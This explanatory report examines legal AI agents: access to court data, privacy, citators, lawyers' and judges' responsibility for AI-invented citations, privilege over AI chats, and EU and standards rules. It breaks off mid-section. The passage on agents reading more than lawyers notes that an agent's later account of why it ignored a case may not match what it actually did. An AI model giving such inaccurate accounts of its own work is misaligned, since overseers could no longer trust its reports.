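Britain's National Archives has published court judgments on its Find Case Law service since 2022. Its standard license lets anyone read, copy and republish them, but it excludes computational analysis, which includes searching in bulk across the collection to extract information. For that, a developer must apply for a separate, free license and explain the purpose and the safeguards.

An agent that opens one judgment for a lawyer presumably needs only the standard license, while a company that indexes the whole collection needs the second license. The distinction can be less clear when an agent opens hundreds of judgments to answer a single research question. UK legislation has no such restriction, which makes some sense because judgments, unlike statutes, describe the lives of named people. But the restriction on judgments also gives officials a say in who may build research tools.

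The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a nonprofit funded by Canada's law societies, is the country's main gatekeeper of legal data. It lets anyone read court decisions for free but forbids bulk downloads. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, a legal AI company, alleging that Caseway had copied about 3.5 million of its records. CanLII argued that it had invested in organizing and improving the records. Caseway maintained that court decisions are public.

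Wallace and Rehaag built their dataset as an open alternative to CanLII. They argue that CanLII's limits leave the best legal technology to well-funded companies, which can obtain the data in other ways. When introduced in 2025, the dataset had more than 116,000 court decisions and 5,000 statutes. Developers can download it in bulk or connect an AI system to it directly. But it holds only a small fraction of what CanLII does, so an agent that finds no relevant case in the dataset can't conclude that none exists.

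### Who should pay for the editorial work

Publishers argue that somebody has to pay the editors. Linking millions of legal points to the right passages takes years of skilled work, which is why ROSS wanted Thomson Reuters' headnotes and why Thomson Reuters refuses to license them. If a competitor could train on that work for free, it would have lower costs than the company that employed the editors. Over time, there might be fewer editors and poorer headnotes for everyone, including agents.

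ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list of filings in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* shows how many industries had a stake in this argument. Film studios, music companies and news publishers filed briefs for Thomson Reuters, as did RELX, which owns LexisNexis, and the American National Standards Institute and six other standards organizations. The standards organizations' concerns about losing sales resemble ASTM's in the UpCodes case.

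The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), library associations, the Internet Archive and Public.Resource.Org filed a joint brief supporting ROSS. A group of newer competitors, the Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), filed another. ROSS argued that its product had increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025).

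The argument for open law concerns the public as well as ROSS. People must obey the law even if they cannot afford a subscription, and with millions of opinions, a right to read them is of little use without a way to find the relevant one. Publishers reply that anyone may build a competing index from the public texts. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports that Thomson Reuters made this point about the opinions ROSS already had.

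That reply depends on the supply of public texts, and for most of American history there was no free bulk copy of them. Harvard Law School scanned some 40 million pages of court decisions, which had never belonged to anyone, but it needed money from Ravel Law, a startup that LexisNexis bought in 2017. The funding agreement restricted commercial use of the data and limited most users to 500 cases a day until 2024, when the decisions became freely available in bulk. Harvard also removed the publishers' headnotes from the volumes still under copyright.

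Publishers have a good claim to be paid for headnotes, but a much weaker claim to be the only practical source of opinions. If a government published complete, dated opinions in a usable format, publishers would keep their copyright in headnotes but lose much of the power it gives them. This would also help agents more than a right to copy headnotes would, because an agent has to cite the opinion anyway.

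### The privacy case against bulk release

Court records contain a lot of personal information, though open-law advocates and publishers both tend to treat legal texts as information about the law. A divorce file or an asylum decision may be public in principle, but the people in it keep some privacy because hardly anyone reads it. American courts call this protection "practical obscurity." It weakens when one person can download every file, and it largely disappears when an agent can read them all and answer questions about a named neighbor.

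Before the current AI systems existed, Globe24h, a website run from Romania, copied court and tribunal decisions from Canadian legal sites. Those sites had kept the decisions out of Google's results, but Globe24h let Google index them and charged people who wanted their names removed quickly. In 2017 Canada's Federal Court ordered the site to take the decisions down. The case makes CanLII's limits on bulk copying easier to understand, even if they also protect CanLII's position.

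France went further in 2019 by making it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide cases. This could protect judges from harassment, but it also blocks useful research. The law could forbid a French version of Rehaag's study, which used Canadian court data to show that a refugee's chance of success in the Federal Court depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

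Privacy is a strong reason to restrict bulk copies of trial filings but a weak one to restrict statutes, which rarely mention private individuals. Appellate opinions fall in between because they can contain painful details but also set precedents that agents must read to do legal research. Courts could replace vulnerable people's names with initials and release the opinions in bulk, while requiring an application for the underlying files. This would do little to hinder an agent answering a question about leasing law.

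### What new citators would change

Even with free access to opinions, an agent has no easy way to tell which ones are still good law. The Free Law Project plans a citator that would add this information to CourtListener. Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for law firms, also plans one. The nonprofit's citator could serve the public and independent developers as well as law firms. Legora's would mainly free its own products from reliance on Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, and its customers would depend on Legora instead.

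Both developers have to work from the opinions if they want to avoid ROSS's problem. A language model can suggest the labels, and lawyers can review the doubtful ones. The Third Circuit did not decide whether a rival may copy KeyCite's labels. A bare statement that one case overruled another is close to a fact, and nobody can own a fact, but many labels reflect an editor's judgment. The subscription contract may forbid copying either kind.

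A new free citator would be useful even if it were no better than the existing ones. If it got about a third of negative treatments wrong, as KeyCite did in Hellyer's study, and its mistakes were independent of KeyCite's, both would be wrong on only about one in nine. The actual improvement would be smaller because citators tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. A small law office that has no subscription now would gain far more than one that already subscribes.

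An open citator would also let outsiders see the passage behind each label, report errors, and delete known overrulings to test whether an agent notices that they are missing. They could measure how much a citator improves agents' scores on Legal Research Bench without a publisher's permission. The citator's coverage would need close attention at first, because any gap in the collection could hide a negative ruling.

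## Who answers for an agent's work in courts and law firms

A lawyer who files a brief is responsible for it, no matter which database the agent searched or who owns the contents. This rule is much older than AI, and courts have mostly applied it to AI unchanged. It works well when a brief cites an invented case, because the lawyer could have looked the case up, but it gives less guidance to a lawyer whose agent has read 300 decisions and cited 12 of them.

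### What a lawyer's signature covers

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading and written motion. By presenting the document, the signer certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," so an honest mistake after proper research does not break the rule. A judge who finds a violation can fine the lawyer and will normally hold the law firm jointly responsible.

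Responsibility for a filing changes little when an agent submits it. The federal rules treat a filing as signed by the lawyer if it comes through the lawyer's electronic account with the lawyer's authorization and name. A lawyer who gave an agent standing permission to file would struggle to argue that the signature was somebody else's.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers lawyers' other duties when they use generative AI. It is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do. Candor requires lawyers to check what they tell a court and correct any false statement of law. Supervision requires managers to set policies and train staff. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its users, a lawyer needs the client's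 informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI.

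The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation website or an established publisher's database. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Possible sanctions range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* also quotes Dame Victoria Sharp, then head of the King's Bench Division, calling for "an appropriate degree of oversight" of AI.

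### When an agent reads more than its lawyer can

Comparing an agent to a trainee is useful because lawyers have never had to read everything their assistants read. A partner who signs a brief usually reads the authorities it cites and trusts the associate's judgment about the cases left out. But an associate can explain why a case seemed unimportant, can lose their license, and also owes duties to the court. An agent has no license or duties, and its later explanation for ignoring a case may not match what happened during the search.

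Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers some shortcuts. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has previously compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate. The opinion does not give a sample size. If a lawyer checks 60 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, or 15 faulty summaries in a set of 300. That error rate may be acceptable for a first look at a company's contracts, but not for a list of the contracts that a merger would terminate.

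The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it successfully before. The later State Farm case shows the risk in this advice, since the lawyer there trusted a legal tool because she believed it checked its own citations.

Omitted contrary decisions are a harder problem than false citations. Under the American model rules, a lawyer must not "knowingly" fail to disclose a controlling decision that directly contradicts the client's position and that the opponent has not mentioned. Suppose an agent working for the company that leased the refrigerated trailers finds a Virginia Supreme Court decision against the company, ranks it low and leaves it out of the memo. The lawyer has not knowingly failed to disclose the decision, though the poor research may breach the duty of competence. English barristers have a stricter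 duty to take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions before the court.

The American wording gives lawyers a reason not to read an agent's log too closely, because they may learn of a decision they have to disclose. A simple remedy is to have the agent list the strongest contrary authorities at the top of every memo. The lawyer would then know about them and could read them in full, which is practical for five decisions but not for 300.

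Existing duties therefore work reasonably well for what a filing contains, but less well for what it omits. They also depend on lawyers being able to recognize a bad answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales considers the gradual loss of that ability a greater long-term danger than AI's mistakes.

### The Crown prosecutor and the case that did not exist

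On October 29, 2026, the High Court in England decided *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. The claimant, now 14, challenged a decision to keep prosecuting him for an offense he allegedly committed at 11. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had made that decision in April and written a record of the reasons. The record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. Both sides later agreed that no such decision exists.

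Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after the senior prosecutor made it, and that the false citation went undetected. The defense did not receive the record until October 7. By October 15, the senior prosecutor had signed a witness statement in which she called the citation an error and said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in that decision either.

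The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that it made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) explains that the boy's barrister accepted that the real question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and that several of them were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge and announced no action over the false citation.

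Bot Mutiny reports that the *Guardian* understood the prosecutor had found the case in an AI summary produced by an internet search. The judgment does not mention AI, and the CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. CPS policy bars AI from making legal decisions and requires people to check AI output.

The record was an internal document not prepared for a court, and the defense found the error only after obtaining the document for the lawsuit. Prosecutors, councils and tax offices write many such records, and opposing lawyers never read most of them. Rules about court filings do not apply to these records, so if an AI agent drafted them, the agency itself would need to check its work.

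It was also the second known incident at the CPS in 2026. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court in an extradition case. The lawyers discovered the errors before the hearing.

### What the case counts can show

In November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 court cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems involving AI tools. It searched published judgments and shared the results with the *Guardian*, according to Bot Mutiny. The problems included more than invented precedents. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence.

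The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a longer list, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list covers the whole UK and includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. An entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. The two totals measure different things, so they don't conflict.

Neither total is an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Twenty-five problem cases would be 1 percent if people used AI in 2,500 cases, but 0.01 percent if they used it in 250,000. The true number of problem cases is also higher than 25 by an unknown amount, because the count leaves out unnoticed errors, cases that settled, and unpublished rulings.

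Publication also distorts comparisons between courts. In Lee's provisional figures, the High Court accounts for 17 percent of entries and the County Court for 5 percent. The County Court handles far more civil claims, but few of its judgments are published. People without lawyers account for 64 percent of entries and legal professionals for 18 percent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Because people without lawyers are also common in the tribunals that supply many of the entries, they do not necessarily make more errors per filing.

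The growth of the list is also hard to interpret. Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. The rise since then could reflect wider use of AI, opponents checking citations more carefully, or more people reporting cases because the list is better known.

The counts do show that the problem has continued despite the warnings in *Ayinde* and that it affects experienced professionals. A court could estimate how often filings cite nonexistent authorities by running a citation checker on a random sample and having people confirm the results. If 20 of 1,000 filings contained a nonexistent authority, the rate for all filings would probably be between about 1 and 3 percent. The court could repeat the audit each year and compare the results with those for filings made before chatbots, which would separate AI's effect from ordinary carelessness.

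### Declarations of AI use

Some courts have responded by requiring lawyers to make declarations or certifications about their use of AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring a certificate at the start of each case. It had to state either that no filing would contain AI-generated text or that a person would check any such text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Canada's Federal Court asks parties to declare at the beginning of a document if it contains AI-generated content.

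Other courts have decided that lawyers' existing duties are enough. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule in 2023 and dropped it the next year. The court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, whatever tools they used.

England is likely to combine the two approaches. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published a final report with 15 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI in statements of case or written arguments, or name the tools. They would remain responsible for those documents under their existing duties. The recommendations will take effect only if the committee that writes the court rules adopts them.

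Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, and experts would have to explain any such use in enough detail for others to test their evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the aim is to keep evidence in the witness's own words. Treating witness evidence differently from briefs makes sense, because a judge can look up a legal citation without knowing who drafted the brief but has no similar way to check whether a witness really remembers what a statement describes.

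A declaration can help with legal arguments too, by telling opponents where to look first. Complete declarations would also supply the missing figure for how often people use AI. But careless lawyers may not make them. In 2025, a Canadian immigration lawyer cited nonexistent cases from an AI research tool without a declaration, and admitted using the tool only after the court had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases. Honest lawyers would soon be declaring AI in nearly every document, because ordinary legal databases and word processors now include it.

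A more useful certificate would cover the citations rather than the use of AI. The lawyer would confirm that someone had opened every cited authority in a named, authoritative source, and would attach a link or a copy. A false certificate would be easy to expose, and the requirement would also catch errors people make without AI. It would mostly repeat what Rule 11 already implies, but a lawyer is less likely to forget a specific step than a general duty.

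### Judges' own use of AI

Judges across England and Wales have access to Microsoft's Copilot on their own computer system, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026). They also have official guidance, updated in October 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Civil Justice Council consults on new rules governing the use of AI* notes that the guidance emphasizes lawyers' full responsibility for everything they put before a court. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice, has described the judiciary's approach as "cautious but positive."

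Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. In 2025, two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or facts. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. That same year, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases.

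Courts cannot fine judges under Rule 11, and the main remedy for a false citation in a judgment is an appeal, which takes time and money and requires the losing party to notice the error. The false citation can also spread further than one in a brief. An agent could later retrieve the authentic text of the judgment from an official database and repeat its account of a case that never existed.

Judges should open every authority they cite, as lawyers must, including any taken from a party's draft order. If an agent summarizes hundreds of exhibits for a judge, the summary may omit evidence that matters, so checking the citations is not enough. The parties can challenge such an omission only if the judgment identifies the evidence behind each finding.

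Agents that handle court paperwork pose a smaller risk, but a misrouted filing can still delay a case. Butler reports that Palm Beach County tested its document agent for weeks or months before using it. The county has moved the clerks who used to sort filings to more complex work and customer service. If the agent misroutes a filing, the court still has to answer for it, because the attorney who submitted it on time has done nothing wrong.

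### People without lawyers

Someone who can't afford a lawyer often has no source of help other than an agent. AI can explain a form, find the relevant rule and make a confused account readable, but it can also produce far more text than a court can handle. Bot Mutiny quotes Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, contrasting three pages from a lawyer with "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI."

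Birss has suggested a strict page limit for people who represent themselves, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026). A limit would save judges time whether or not a person used AI, but it would not make citations more reliable. The Civil Justice Council also wants urgent guidance for these litigants, but its working group had no mandate to write it.

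People without lawyers are responsible for their own filings. Rule 11 applies to them, but what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. A person with no legal training or paid database cannot do what a law firm can. Free access to authoritative sources would help them more than it would help lawyers. A court could also provide a free tool that checks whether each cited case exists and shows the relevant passage.

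Every US state bars people without a license from practicing law, which usually includes applying the law to a particular person's situation. These rules have troubled software companies for decades. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to unauthorized practice of law. The state legislature soon exempted software clearly labeled as no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside.

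Besides filling in forms, an agent can choose which claims to bring, write the arguments and submit them. Courts have yet to settle whether the company behind such an agent is practicing law or its users are representing themselves with a tool. Treating the company as practicing law protects people from bad advice but could deprive them of the only advice they can afford.

English law is more permissive. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, for authorized people, but general legal advice is not one of them. A company therefore doesn't need a license to offer an agent that explains tenants' rights. If the agent started and ran a tenant's lawsuit, the company could be conducting litigation illegally unless a regulator had authorized the company to do so.

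When no lawyer is involved, the user bears most of the risk. A client can complain to a regulator about a negligent lawyer or sue the lawyer, who will usually have insurance, but a chatbot user's contract probably limits the company's liability. Consumer law gives users some protection against false advertising. DoNotPay, an American company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

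### When the other side can read an AI conversation

Two American doctrines may protect an agent's log from disclosure to the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation and protects a lawyer's opinions and strategy most strongly. Courts began to apply both doctrines to AI conversations in earnest in 2026.

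In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read about 31 documents that an executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare. The documents were about his possible defenses, and his lawyers had not told him to prepare them. The FBI seized them when it arrested him.

Judge Jed Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a lawyer and a client.
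2. They were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
3. Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, a point the judge considered closer. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer.

The work product doctrine did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them. But Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent" if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

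The third reason creates an odd conflict with the rules on unauthorized practice. A company that adds a disclaimer to avoid appearing to practice law weakens its users' claim that they were seeking legal advice.

Other courts have reached different results, mostly because different people were using the AI:

| Case | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI*; *Concord v. Anthropic* | Lawyers | Prompts and outputs treated as work product |
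| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but the plaintiff had to name the AI tools |
| *United States v. Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Not protected |

Inside Class Actions' *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) discusses the first two cases. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* explains that the others differ because someone without a lawyer is both the party and the advocate, so the materials show an advocate's thinking. Heppner already had lawyers and was working independently of them. The *Warner* court also reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons," so using one does not disclose material to an opponent.

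The retired judge Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, argue that Rakoff wrongly treated Claude as a person. They say typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor, where a company's storage of the text does not by itself destroy confidentiality. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, reply that a word processor does not normally learn from what people type. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from several language models, so a distinctive fact could in theory reappear in another user's conversation. Langan, Herrera and Nugent also point out that Rakoff had to follow appeals court decisions that limited work product in criminal cases to material prepared by lawyers or at their request.

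The training argument is weak if a user has opted out of training or a firm's contract forbids it. McCormack and Klapper therefore have the stronger argument on confidentiality for most law firms' agents. Their answer to Rakoff's first reason is weaker, since a conversation with a word processor would not be privileged either. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) worry about the effect on people who rely on AI for legal help, and compare Claude to a translator. Someone who uses AI to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer could now be creating evidence for the other side.

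A law firm's own log has a stronger claim to protection than Heppner's documents, because lawyers direct the agent and usually have a contract that protects the data. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Heppner* left open whether a lawyer's use of AI is protected and whether a non-public tool would change the analysis. Courts in New York and Texas have since protected AI-assisted litigation work, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*. Work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation, so if an agent reviews a contract when no dispute is expected, the firm has to rely on attorney-client privilege instead.

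### Keeping a log without exposing the client

A fuller log is more useful to an opponent who gains access to it. It may contain the client's account of events, the weaknesses the lawyer asked about and the arguments the lawyer abandoned. Keeping no log is also risky. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. A federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and subject to disclosure, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

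Logs can also help explain an error. In one of the English cases counted by the Bureau, a junior solicitor used an invented quotation from a fictitious statute. The judge examined the chat logs and found that the AI tool had produced "nonsense." A lawyer who uses a log as a defense should expect to show more than the helpful parts, since courts are reluctant to let a party rely on some privileged material while withholding the rest.

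Confidential documents create a further difficulty. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark dispute in Kansas, a protective order restricted how each side could use the other's confidential documents. Before submitting any to an AI tool, a party had to certify in writing that it could delete them afterward, keep unauthorized people out and provide a secure environment. Alan Tillman, who represented himself, kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to it, but argued that he had not uploaded anything.

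The court ruled on December 2, 2026, that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal costs. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings he had prepared with it. The ruling matters for any firm whose agent can search shared folders, because a lawyer may give the agent access to protected files without choosing to send it any documents.

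Tillman could delete his own copies, but he told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems." Few law firms could inspect those systems either, though they can negotiate a contract that limits how long the provider keeps data. Other judges have focused on such terms. In *Morgan*, the court allowed confidential material to go only to AI providers whose contracts bar them from training on it, according to *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026). *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes an order that allowed only secure, closed systems for the evidence exchanged in that case.

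A firm can ease these conflicts by dividing the log. One part would list the source, version, retrieval date and a hash of the text for each authority cited in a filing. Because the filing already names these authorities, the firm could give this part to the court with little risk. A second part, which the firm keeps private, would contain the prompts, the client's facts and the rejected sources. Even a list of everything the agent read could reveal strategy. The Third Circuit protected a lawyer's selection of documents for that reason in *Sporck v. Peil* in 1985.

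A judge who suspected that an agent had found a controlling decision and left it out would need to see the second part. The judge could read it privately or issue an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets parties disclose privileged material in a case without giving up the privilege.

After dividing the log, the firm still has to decide how long to keep it, since a protective order may require the firm to delete documents that a reviewer would later want to see. If the order allows it, the firm could delete its copies at the end of the case and keep only their identifiers and hashes. In a dispute like Airbnb's, the company would still have the originals, so a reviewer could compare the hashes and confirm which files the agent had read.

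## Which standards and approval conditions could apply before release

Fines and other sanctions usually come after an agent's mistake has reached a court or a client. Governments and regulators can also set conditions that a legal agent must meet before anyone relies on it. Some are in general AI rules, while others come from bodies that have approved or launched a particular service.

### The EU's rules for tools that help judges

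The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems meant to help "a judicial authority" research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration (Springlex, 2024). *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, gives bias, errors and opacity as the main risks.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed their start from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market may get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

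In May 2026 the European Commission presented draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they will not be binding even once adopted, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

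The European Commission's examples include a system that reads the facts of a case and helps a judge identify the relevant laws and precedents, and a system that drafts judgments. Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft, so a judge's promise to read every draft judgment would not change it.

Preparatory tasks are exempt. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives supplying regulatory references as an example, which seems very close to identifying the relevant law. A tool that returns section 574b of Germany's Civil Code when a clerk types in the number is probably exempt, but one that reads the file of a tenancy dispute and proposes that section probably is not. Developers can't avoid the rules by splitting such a tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission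 would assess the modules together.

The wording leaves out law firms and the public. If a judge, a landlord's lawyer and a tenant all ask the same agent whether a tenant can object to a notice by email, only the judge's use is high-risk. Treating the lawyer's use differently from the judge's makes some sense, because a lawyer has professional duties and an opponent who will look for mistakes, while a judge's mistake can become a binding order. But the tenant has neither legal training nor a lawyer to check the answer, and may move out without objecting. The Act's main protection for the tenant is a right to know that the adviser is an AI system.

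### What the general standards require

Three other instruments could guide a developer or a court. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018.

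| Instrument | Force | Data | Logging | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 | Training and test data must be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months | A person must be able to override or stop the system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with outside certification | The organization sets quality requirements and records where data came from | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | The organization assigns roles and sets rules for responsible use |
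| NIST framework | Voluntary | Developers should document data and test whether the system is reliable | Developers should monitor the system and record incidents | The organization should define and document human oversight |
| Council of Europe charter | Guidance | Court decisions should come from certified sources and stay unaltered | The processing should be traceable | Judges should be able to review the data and depart from the result |

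None of these contains a test of whether an agent retrieves an authentic text in the version in force on the relevant date. The EU's data rules cover the data used to train, validate and test a system, whereas an agent's legal database is usually a collection that it searches after training. The Act separately requires a court that controls the input to a high-risk system to ensure that the input is relevant. One could argue that a repealed section is irrelevant to a new case, but a court ruling or clearer guidance would be needed to settle that.

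The logging rule has a similar gap. The Act requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces to log which reference database they searched. It does not require this of legal tools, although a reviewer needs the same information.

The Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, but the developer has some choice of measure. A developer could truthfully publish a high partial-credit score and omit a much lower all-pass rate, and a court that bought the system might not realize how often its answers were incomplete. An outside body might not notice either, because developers of justice systems assess their own compliance.

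ISO/IEC 42001 addresses sources more directly because it covers the origin of data throughout a system's life. But a firm that copies outdated statutes from a private website and correctly records where it got them has still documented their origin. Certification means that an auditor has examined how the organization manages AI, but it doesn't establish that a particular agent gives correct answers.

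NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends verifying the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during use. These checks would catch invented cases, and a careful tester might also look for repealed statutes, but the recommendation doesn't address when a law is in force or set a pass mark. In early 2026, NIST opened an initiative on standards for agents, starting with security, identity and permissions. That work could help establish which agent entered a database, but not whether the statute it found was still in force.

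The Council of Europe's charter has the most relevant wording, since it calls for court decisions to come from "certified sources." But it does not define certification in enough detail for a tester to apply, and it was written for machine learning on court decisions rather than for agents that search statutes by date.

It would be unfair to criticize ISO or NIST too much for this, because their standards also have to work for hospitals and banks. The omission is harder to excuse in rules written specifically for courts. A court could fill it in a purchasing contract with a fairly simple test:

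1. Choose 100 provisions whose amendment dates are known, including some recent and some obscure ones.
2. Ask the agent for each provision as it stood the day before the amendment took effect and on the day it took effect.
3. Compare all 200 texts with the official originals and amending acts.
4. Remove ten provisions from the database and check that the agent reports them missing instead of answering from memory.

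This would test only whether the agent can retrieve the right wording. To test whether it can choose the right date, the court would also need questions that, like those in the Chinese tests, describe events without stating which date matters.

### What MCP leaves open

MCP, a common connection standard, supports checks on whether an agent has permission to connect to a database. A June 2025 revision added an optional field for the date a resource last changed, which is closer to the date a database recorded a change than to the date a law took effect.

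MCP has no standard fields for when a provision was in force, its official status or a hash of its text. Database owners can add these, but an agent that connects to several databases may find them in different forms or not at all. Publishers could fix this by agreeing on a few common fields, including a shared identifier for each law.

The protocol's documentation has recommended logging tool use for audit, but does not define a complete legal audit record or how long to keep it. Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents work together. Walker describes a chain in which one agent retrieves a document, passes it to another and triggers an action with no person involved. Even if each company logs its own part perfectly, there might be no record of the whole chain.

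*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. For example, an agent may use a paralegal's valid login to email a settlement offer to the finance company in the trailer dispute. The login shows that the software allowed the email, but not that the hauler had agreed to the offer.

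The Legal Context Protocol, described in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026), addresses a narrower problem. It lets two agents making a deal find the contract terms and store a hash of those terms with the payment. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, launched it with several companies in June 2026. Despite its name, the protocol isn't a source of statutes or case law, and the AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* states that it does not solve hallucinations or the question of an agent's authority.

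### The AULA proposal

Blycha and colleagues' answer to the authority problem is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which they proposed in November 2026. It has three main parts:
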